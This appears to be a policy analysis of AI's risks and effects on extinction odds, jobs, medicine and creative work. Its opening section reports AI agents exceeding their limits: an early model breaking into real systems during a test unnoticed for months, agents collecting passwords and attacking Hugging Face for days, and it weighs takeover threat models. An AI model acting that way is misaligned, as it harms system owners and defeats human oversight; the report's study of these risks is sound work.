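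Both exercises predate the AI agents of 2026. Futrelle reports that in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger has seen much more recent evidence than the survey respondents had, but this is one person's estimate.

Carlsmith's report shows how someone can arrive at such a number. His estimates come to 52% for the first step of the argument, 40% for the second if the first holds, 65% for the third and 38% for the last:

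0.52 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.38 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

He later raised this to more than 10%. Someone convinced by the progress of 2026 that the first step was certain would get about 10% using his other numbers. If Thorstad then persuaded them to cut the third step from 65% to 10%, their estimate would fall to 1.5%. So most of the disagreement comes from the steps with the least evidence. Multiplying the steps can also bias the estimate downward, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and the product of several cautious guesses can be very small.

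Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can check estimates such as a 5% chance of extinction from AI against a track record. The estimates also aren't independent, since many of the experts have read the same books and talked to one another. But anyone deciding whether to restrict AI has to assume something about the odds, and leaving the risk out treats it as zero. Stating a number at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it.

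Estimates for a single model are easier to connect to evidence. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having been public for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into real systems during a January test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The break-in doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which concerned a much worse outcome, but the delay in discovering it means that a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

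### How well each step holds up

The table splits each of the last two steps in two because the evidence is much better for their milder parts than for their catastrophic ones. "Inferred" means a claim goes beyond what anyone has seen but follows fairly naturally from it. "Conjectured" means a claim rests mainly on argument.

| Step | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI that outdoes the best humans at what brings power | Inferred | Progress is rapid in mathematics, coding and hacking, but judgment still lags |
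| Some AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend | Observed | Models at several companies attacked real systems to complete a test |
| Some AI gathers access and resources to serve those goals | Observed, in one major incident | OpenAI's agents collected passwords for the group |
| Some AI seeks enough power to disempower humanity | Conjectured | No known system has tried, and the theoretical arguments have gaps |
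| People fail to notice or stop AI for a while | Observed | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days |
| People permanently lose control | Conjectured | Staff stopped the agents once they understood what was happening |

If a hidden group of agents survived a determined search by a company's security team, that would be a reason to raise the last grade. There would be reason to doubt that the second step will lead to the fourth if a long series of more capable models stopped when they reached a forbidden system, even with their safeguards off.

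## What has AI done for workers so far?

AI's effect on work is easier to study than the risk of extinction, because millions of people already use it in their jobs and employers keep records of whom they hire and pay. The optimistic claim about work has four steps:

1. AI lets each worker produce more per hour.
2. Costs fall, and competition makes businesses cut their prices.
3. Customers buy more at the lower prices.
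4. The extra spending, there and elsewhere in the economy, creates enough new jobs to replace the ones AI removed.

Employment and real wages eventually grew after computers spread through offices, but several things could prevent that with AI. Workers may have to spend the time AI saves them on checking its output. A business with few competitors can keep the savings as profit. Even if prices fall, customers may not buy more; a household, for example, needs only one tax return a year. Any new jobs may also go to AI, or to people with different skills from those who lost the old ones.

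Suppose AI raises output per hour by 25% at an accounting firm with 100 employees. If the firm gets no new business, it needs only 80 of them. If lower prices bring in 10% more business, it needs 88. It needs all 100 only if business grows by 25%. So a trial can provide good evidence that AI makes workers more productive without showing whether they will keep their jobs.

### What the trials measured

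The best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace is by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An employer was introducing an AI assistant to its customer support agents in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting, 5,179 in all. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that new and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little. This is probably because the assistant passed on the habits of good agents to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a customer service field experiment at Alibaba, suggests that AI can even disrupt the work of top performers.

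If the number of customer problems stays the same, a 14% gain in productivity lets a company handle them with about 12% fewer agents. Customer support is also one of the occupations in which young Americans' job prospects have since worsened.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 software developers list 246 tasks on projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, tasks took them 19% longer with AI, and afterward they still believed it had sped them up. This gives some reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

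METR (2026) then began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now finished 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have raised the average speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

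The first trial is now a poor guide to what AI can do. Its tasks took two hours on average, about twice the best models' time horizon at the time, and time horizons have become much longer since. Newer agents also make time spent per task a less useful measure. A developer can work on one task while an agent runs on another, or take on a project that would not have been worth doing by hand.

Studies of recent agents have to rely on weaker methods. Epoch AI, a research organization, examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. But AI models supplied those time estimates. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that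 this should at least double each person's research output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, because AI can easily write long code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Programmers at AI companies have probably gained a lot, but those companies have the newest models and the staff who know them best, so an insurance office, for example, may get much less from the same tools.

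### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

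Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, since workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or be laid off than before. Base pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Anthropic's Claude most. One would expect all of this if AI were replacing beginners.

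But jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, and other changes have affected office jobs since 2022. The researchers tested several of these changes by adjusting for each occupation's characteristics. The table compares employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment for | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | Statistically significant (p < 0.05)? |
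|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Working from home | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | No |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

Interest rates were a plausible explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But the jobs they affect most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The adjustment for interest rates is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected businesses that make goods. Replying to critics in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

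Education is a more serious problem, because about half the gap disappears when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. One reason could be that the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work. Another possible reason is that AI is good at the things people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. These data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

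The size of the gap may also reflect ADP's customers, which tend to be larger companies. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, both sources showed similar gaps of more than 20 points. So the decline among young office workers looks real, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole. Payroll data also leave out most freelancers, including many writers and artists.

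### Why Denmark looks different

Danish records let researchers check which employers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how chatbot users and similar non-users fared before and after ChatGPT arrived.

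They found no average effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and could rule out one larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they had become much more productive. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what AI wrote. These new tasks slightly support the fourth step of the optimistic claim, though a new task is much less than a new job.

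Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had fallen in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that companies buy AI and stop hiring beginners.

The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. A marketing agency that doesn't use AI might stop hiring juniors because its clients now write their own advertisements with ChatGPT. Those juniors would miss out on jobs because of AI, but the Danish method would miss this effect because it would count the agency among the employers without AI. It would also miss the effect if an employer without AI held off hiring because it expected AI to do the work next year. The American method would capture both cases, along with anything else that hurts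 the same occupations.

The Danish records end in 2024, before agents could do much office work, while the American gap kept growing into mid-2026. But the American gap began to open when AI was much weaker, and exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They had boomed during the pandemic and then fallen back to their earlier position by November 2022. If they were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. AI probably caused some of this decline, and more of the recent part than of the beginning.

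### What the rest of the labor market shows

A shortage of entry-level jobs in some occupations hasn't led to a surge in graduate unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June to August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made no difference. This is more consistent with the payroll data than it seems, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a warehouse is not unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

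Yale's Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of occupations with those during earlier technological shifts and found no "discernible disruption" in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Study*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment. By contrast, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike the recorded fall, the 1.5 million estimate depends on assuming that growth from 2005 to 2019 would have continued. The researchers say that interest rates and the end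 of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

Workers' own reports are more encouraging. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But 3% is fewer than 40 people, and workers can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised.

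The latest monthly job figures are weak, but AI isn't clearly the cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0% only because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. Huge investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. These figures don't resemble the job losses Sanders warned of, but he was describing a whole decade.

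### Who got the gains in 2026?

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Such estimates can change a lot. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the same quarter. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. AI may be helping, but productivity growth is not yet extraordinary.

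Workers got a small part of the gain. Their hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 0.7% over the year after inflation, less than a third as fast as productivity. Wages alone rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less than before. Workers' share of what businesses produce fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

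Companies did much better. Over the year, nonfinancial corporations' labor cost per unit produced fell 0.8%, while their profit per unit rose 18.7%. On the optimistic account, competition should have turned much of that gain into lower prices. These figures cover the entire economy, and most of those profits probably had little to do with AI. Labor's share had also been falling long before ChatGPT. Still, higher productivity doesn't automatically raise pay, and these figures are a reason to worry that it won't, even if AI proves as useful as its makers hope.

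### What governments should do before jobs disappear

Some labor policies take years to set up but cost little if the job losses never come. Those should come first.

Better data is the most urgent need and the cheapest to meet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly publishes a tracker of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but it depends on one company's confidential payroll records. Government surveys include too few young people in each occupation to settle the question. American employers already report each worker's pay to state unemployment agencies every quarter, and governments could require them to report the worker's occupation too. Results also need to come out faster. The Danish study appeared 15 months after its data ended, and by METR's latest estimate, the length of task AI can handle grows about eighteenfold in that time.

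Unemployment insurance needs attention before mass layoffs, because a system that pays claims slowly is hard to repair while millions of people are applying. It also generally covers only people who have lost a job, so graduates who never found one receive nothing, even though the shortage of entry-level jobs is the best evidence so far that AI has harmed workers. Congress could extend some support to new entrants and have benefits lengthen automatically when unemployment rises. The automatic extensions will cost almost nothing if AI creates as many jobs as it removes.

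Changing taxes is slower and more contentious. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, so if income moves from wages to profits, revenue falls just as more people need help. Legislators should work out in advance how they would replace the lost revenue. Workers will also have more leverage to win a share of the gains while employers still need them. A tax on AI can wait, because nobody knows how to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them better at their jobs. The employment data suggest that the second kind does little harm.

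Larger programs can also wait for evidence. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because a tight job market gives workers more choice and bargaining power. This is a good plan for an economy with many people out of work, but with unemployment at 4%, a large jobs program would mostly compete for people who already have jobs. A permanent basic income would be expensive and hard to withdraw, and mass retraining requires knowing which occupations will still have openings in five years.

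Waiting is risky because AI could improve faster than legislatures can respond. If Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs is right, legislatures may have only a few years, and hiring can stop long before anyone agrees on the cause. Governments can reduce this risk by passing the larger programs in advance and having them start when a measurable condition is met, such as a sustained fall in employment, including among experienced workers, across occupations exposed to AI.

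## What has AI done for patients so far?

Nobody can yet test Amodei's prediction that powerful AI would bring cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But doctors and patients already use weaker systems, and researchers have tested several in large trials. Those trials are more informative than the accuracy scores AI companies publish, because an accurate system helps a patient only if somebody acts on its output and that improves the patient's health.

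### Reading scans

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to that method or to screening in which an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one read the rest, and the AI also helped them spot possible tumors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading.

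Some of the cancers that screening finds grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those only hurts the patient. A better test than the number of cancers found is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly did.

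Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. But the calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success, so the percentage would have risen even if all the extra cancers were harmless. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, they probably weren't all harmless, because most were invasive, although they were small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. The trial is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists a lot of work without making screening worse, but weaker evidence that AI saves lives.

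AI also helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. But using AI may make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers did without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

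Something else may have changed at the same time, such as which patients had colonoscopies without AI. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. The gain with AI in the first study was more than twice the loss without it in the second, so a clinic that always uses AI would probably still benefit overall, but one that uses it only on some days might not.

Wrong suggestions from AI can also mislead doctors. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of scans correctly, compared with 82% when it was right. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, so the experiment shows how much radiologists can defer to AI, but not how often they do so in hospitals.

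### Advising clinicians

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. A later randomized trial did not confirm that patients were healthier as a result.

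In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave an AI decision support tool to about half of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

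NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. But a result that changes direction after adjustment needs confirming, and one of the researchers told NPR that this would take about 139,000 people.

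The tool still looks worth having. Expert reviewers judged that clinicians with AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The researchers found no sign that it harmed anyone, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

However, clinicians often didn't fully follow the AI's advice when it was good. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

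American doctors have had similar trouble. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Telling doctors to always follow AI's advice wouldn't solve this, because it is sometimes wrong and they can't easily tell when. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions without warning them that some of the AI's answers were incorrect. AI made the doctors more accurate overall, but also led them to accept some of its mistakes.

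### Failures that are hard to see

A doctor who sees one patient at a time may never notice that an AI system is performing badly. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

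AI systems can also work less well for some groups. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that predicting illness instead of cost would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs accurately, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

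Insurers may be using AI to refuse care. In a 2023 lawsuit in Minnesota, patients' families accused UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. They alleged that patients who appealed usually won but that very few did. The company has said that it doesn't use the program to decide coverage. If the allegations are true, AI made it cheaper to refuse people care.

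These systems are much simpler than frontier AI, and stopping work on more capable models would not have fixed any of them. Testing each system independently before hospitals and insurers adopted it, and reporting the results by group, would have been much more useful.

### Advising patients directly

About a third of American adults used chatbots for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026). To test whether this helps, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having one of ten medical problems (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Participants had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

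When given the full description, the AI models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would, and were no better at deciding what to do. Many left out important symptoms, and some ignored good suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

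The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but a newer one wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem, because even an excellent doctor can't take account of a symptom that nobody mentions. A doctor would ask about symptoms, though, and a chatbot can too. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot, all based on the same model. In one version, users led the conversation. The other four interviewed users first, and their accuracy, meaning how often the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five, was about 28% higher on average.

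The chatbot was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't examine patients or ask their own questions. The study didn't measure whether patients got better.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested another Google system, AMIE, on 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the doctors who watched every conversation never had to stop one. Reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors. But the patients' doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so we can't tell how they would have done without it. These doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

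The clearest benefit so far is saved time. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Patients who first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot needed 3.1 minutes with the specialist instead of 4.4, and found it easier to communicate. The researchers found no sign in the doctors' notes that they were simply copying the AI. The chatbot ran on a small, already outdated OpenAI model, which suggests that useful medical tools don't always need the latest AI.

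Emergencies are a greater worry. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The test used written cases, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the failure comes from how researchers set up such tests. By contrast, Xi (2026), in 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study in which an AI symptom checker helped people choose suitable care. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial, which will recruit patients across the United States and should help settle the question.

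### How far one drug has got

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is one of the best tests so far of whether AI can speed up medicine.

In an early (Phase 2a) trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more after 12 weeks than at the start, Insilico Medicine (2026) reports. Patients on a placebo lost 20.3 milliliters, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. These results are promising but imprecise. The placebo group's confidence interval ran from a loss of 116 milliliters to a gain of 76, and the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

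Insilico's Phase 3 trial has to show that the drug's benefit is real and lasts. It will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico announced the trial's start in July 2026 and reported the first dose that September in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, where the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company had already saved some time by skipping the usual intermediate trial in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. It could have done the same with a drug designed by hand, and skipping that trial makes an expensive failure in Phase 3 more likely.

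Insilico's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company takes 9 to 18 months to find a molecule worth developing. After that, he told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Thirteen months passed between publication of the Phase 2a results and the announcement of Phase 3, and another two before the first dose. Even if AI could design a drug in a day, a company like Insilico would save at most 18 months, because doctors would still have to recruit patients and monitor their lungs for a year.

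AI might save much more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Rentosertib alone can't show whether AI does this, and we won't know until more AI-designed drugs have finished Phase 3. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that its field was still looking for "its first big win".

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

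Whether slowing AI would cause deaths, as Andreessen claims, depends on which AI is slowed. The table shows what each medical benefit needs and what is delaying it.

| Benefit | AI it needs | Main obstacle now |
|---|---|---|
| Better breast screening | A specialized system that already exists | Adoption, and evidence about deaths |
| Checking clinicians' work | Existing general models | Getting clinicians to act on good advice |
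| Advising patients | Existing general models that ask the right questions | Design and testing with real patients |
| Rentosertib | None, since the molecule exists | A Phase 3 trial and approval |
| Cures nobody has discovered | Probably more capable AI | Discovery, then years of trials |

A pause in training more capable general models would do little damage to the first four. A specialized system reads the mammograms in Sweden, so better general models wouldn't help there, and even improvements to the specialized system have limits. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, researchers tested two versions of it on old scans from women who later developed interval cancers. The older version gave its highest risk score to 45.0% of these scans, and the newer one to 44.5%. In Kenya, the AI's urgent advice was already sound in nine cases out of ten. OpenAI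 blames slow progress in health care on a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them.

More capable models would probably still help somewhat. They may ask better questions without special instructions, and most of these trials tested models that were out of date when the results appeared. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year, so even a small improvement could help many people if doctors used it well.

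The claim is much stronger for cures that nobody has discovered. If a cure takes one year to find and seven to test, and can go into trials as soon as it is ready, then finding it a year later means that patients get it a year later, and the people it would have saved in that year die because of the delay. People who favor a pause sometimes answer that clinical trials are the real bottleneck, so faster discovery wouldn't help. That is true only if good drugs are already waiting for money, laboratories or volunteers, because then a new one would just make the line longer.

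Andreessen is right that a pause could lead to deaths, possibly a great many, if more capable AI would find cures that people and existing models would not. If it would eventually save a million lives a year, delaying all of its benefits by a year would lead to about a million more deaths. Nobody knows the real number, and the trials so far don't show it because they tested much weaker systems. Whether avoiding the dangers of AI would justify those deaths is a separate question.

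A slowdown would do less harm if it exempted specialized medical systems and existing models. With or without a slowdown, governments can also save lives sooner by funding the large trials that companies and charities haven't funded, starting with one big enough to show whether a tool that costs 4 cents per patient keeps people healthy.

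## Has AI helped or harmed creative work?

Many illustrators, writers and musicians would welcome a slowdown in AI, though it could deprive patients of new cures. They say that AI companies copied their work without asking or paying, and now sell products that replace them. The companies answer that AI lets people make songs and pictures they never had the money or training to make, and lets professionals do more in less time. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) puts the number of people using Suno, an AI music app, at 25 million. Both claims can be true, because AI often helps different people from those it harms.

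### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had access to AI. Writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than those who worked alone. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

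However, the stories people wrote with AI were more alike. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the full range of similarity among stories people wrote alone. Nobody would notice this modest loss from reading a single story. Doshi and Hauser compare it to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers have a narrower choice of stories.

The loss grows as more people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of creators use AI, variety equals:

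(1 − x)² × H + 2x(1 − x) × M + x² × A

Suppose two works that people made alone differ by 1 on average, two works they made with AI differ by 0.4, and a work of one kind differs from a work of the other by 0.9. If variety is the average difference between any two works, it falls only from 1 to 0.976 when the first 10% of creators adopt AI. When the last 10% adopt it, variety falls from 0.496 to 0.4, which is four times as much. So the damage could be hard to see until nearly everyone is using the same model.

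In one of the team's tasks, people had to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. They suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from an AI model all involved dark matter. Quality rose most and variety fell most when users copied what the model wrote.

More recent models haven't solved this problem. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) gave 10,272 story premises to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the results with published human stories based on the same premises. They ignored style and looked only at choices such as how the plot unfolds. The models tended to overexplain their themes and write tidy plots with a single thread, while people used more flashbacks and morally ambiguous choices. The five models' stories also resembled one another, so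 switching to another company's AI may not help much. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because editors had already selected the human stories for publication.

People can recover some of the variety by using AI differently. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested stories produced in stages of planning, writing and revision, using GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories varied more than those AI wrote alone, and raters found them about as creative. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which people rewarded for originality produced more varied writing than people rewarded only for quality. The first group still used AI but copied less of its text.

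Studies outside the laboratory are more favorable to AI. According to *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, creators who adopted image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't, though the adopters may have been more inventive to begin with. Goldberg and Lam found that in a market for images, AI crowded out human work, but the quality and variety on sale rose. Variety can rise simply because many more images go on sale, even if the AI images resemble one another. Goldberg and Lam concluded that their findings don't support a ban, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

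### Competing with a model of yourself

AI can now write well enough to worry professional writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that graduates of leading writing programs and AI models wrote in the style of famous authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and a few examples. After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for fidelity to the author's style. General readers favored the AI passages even more.

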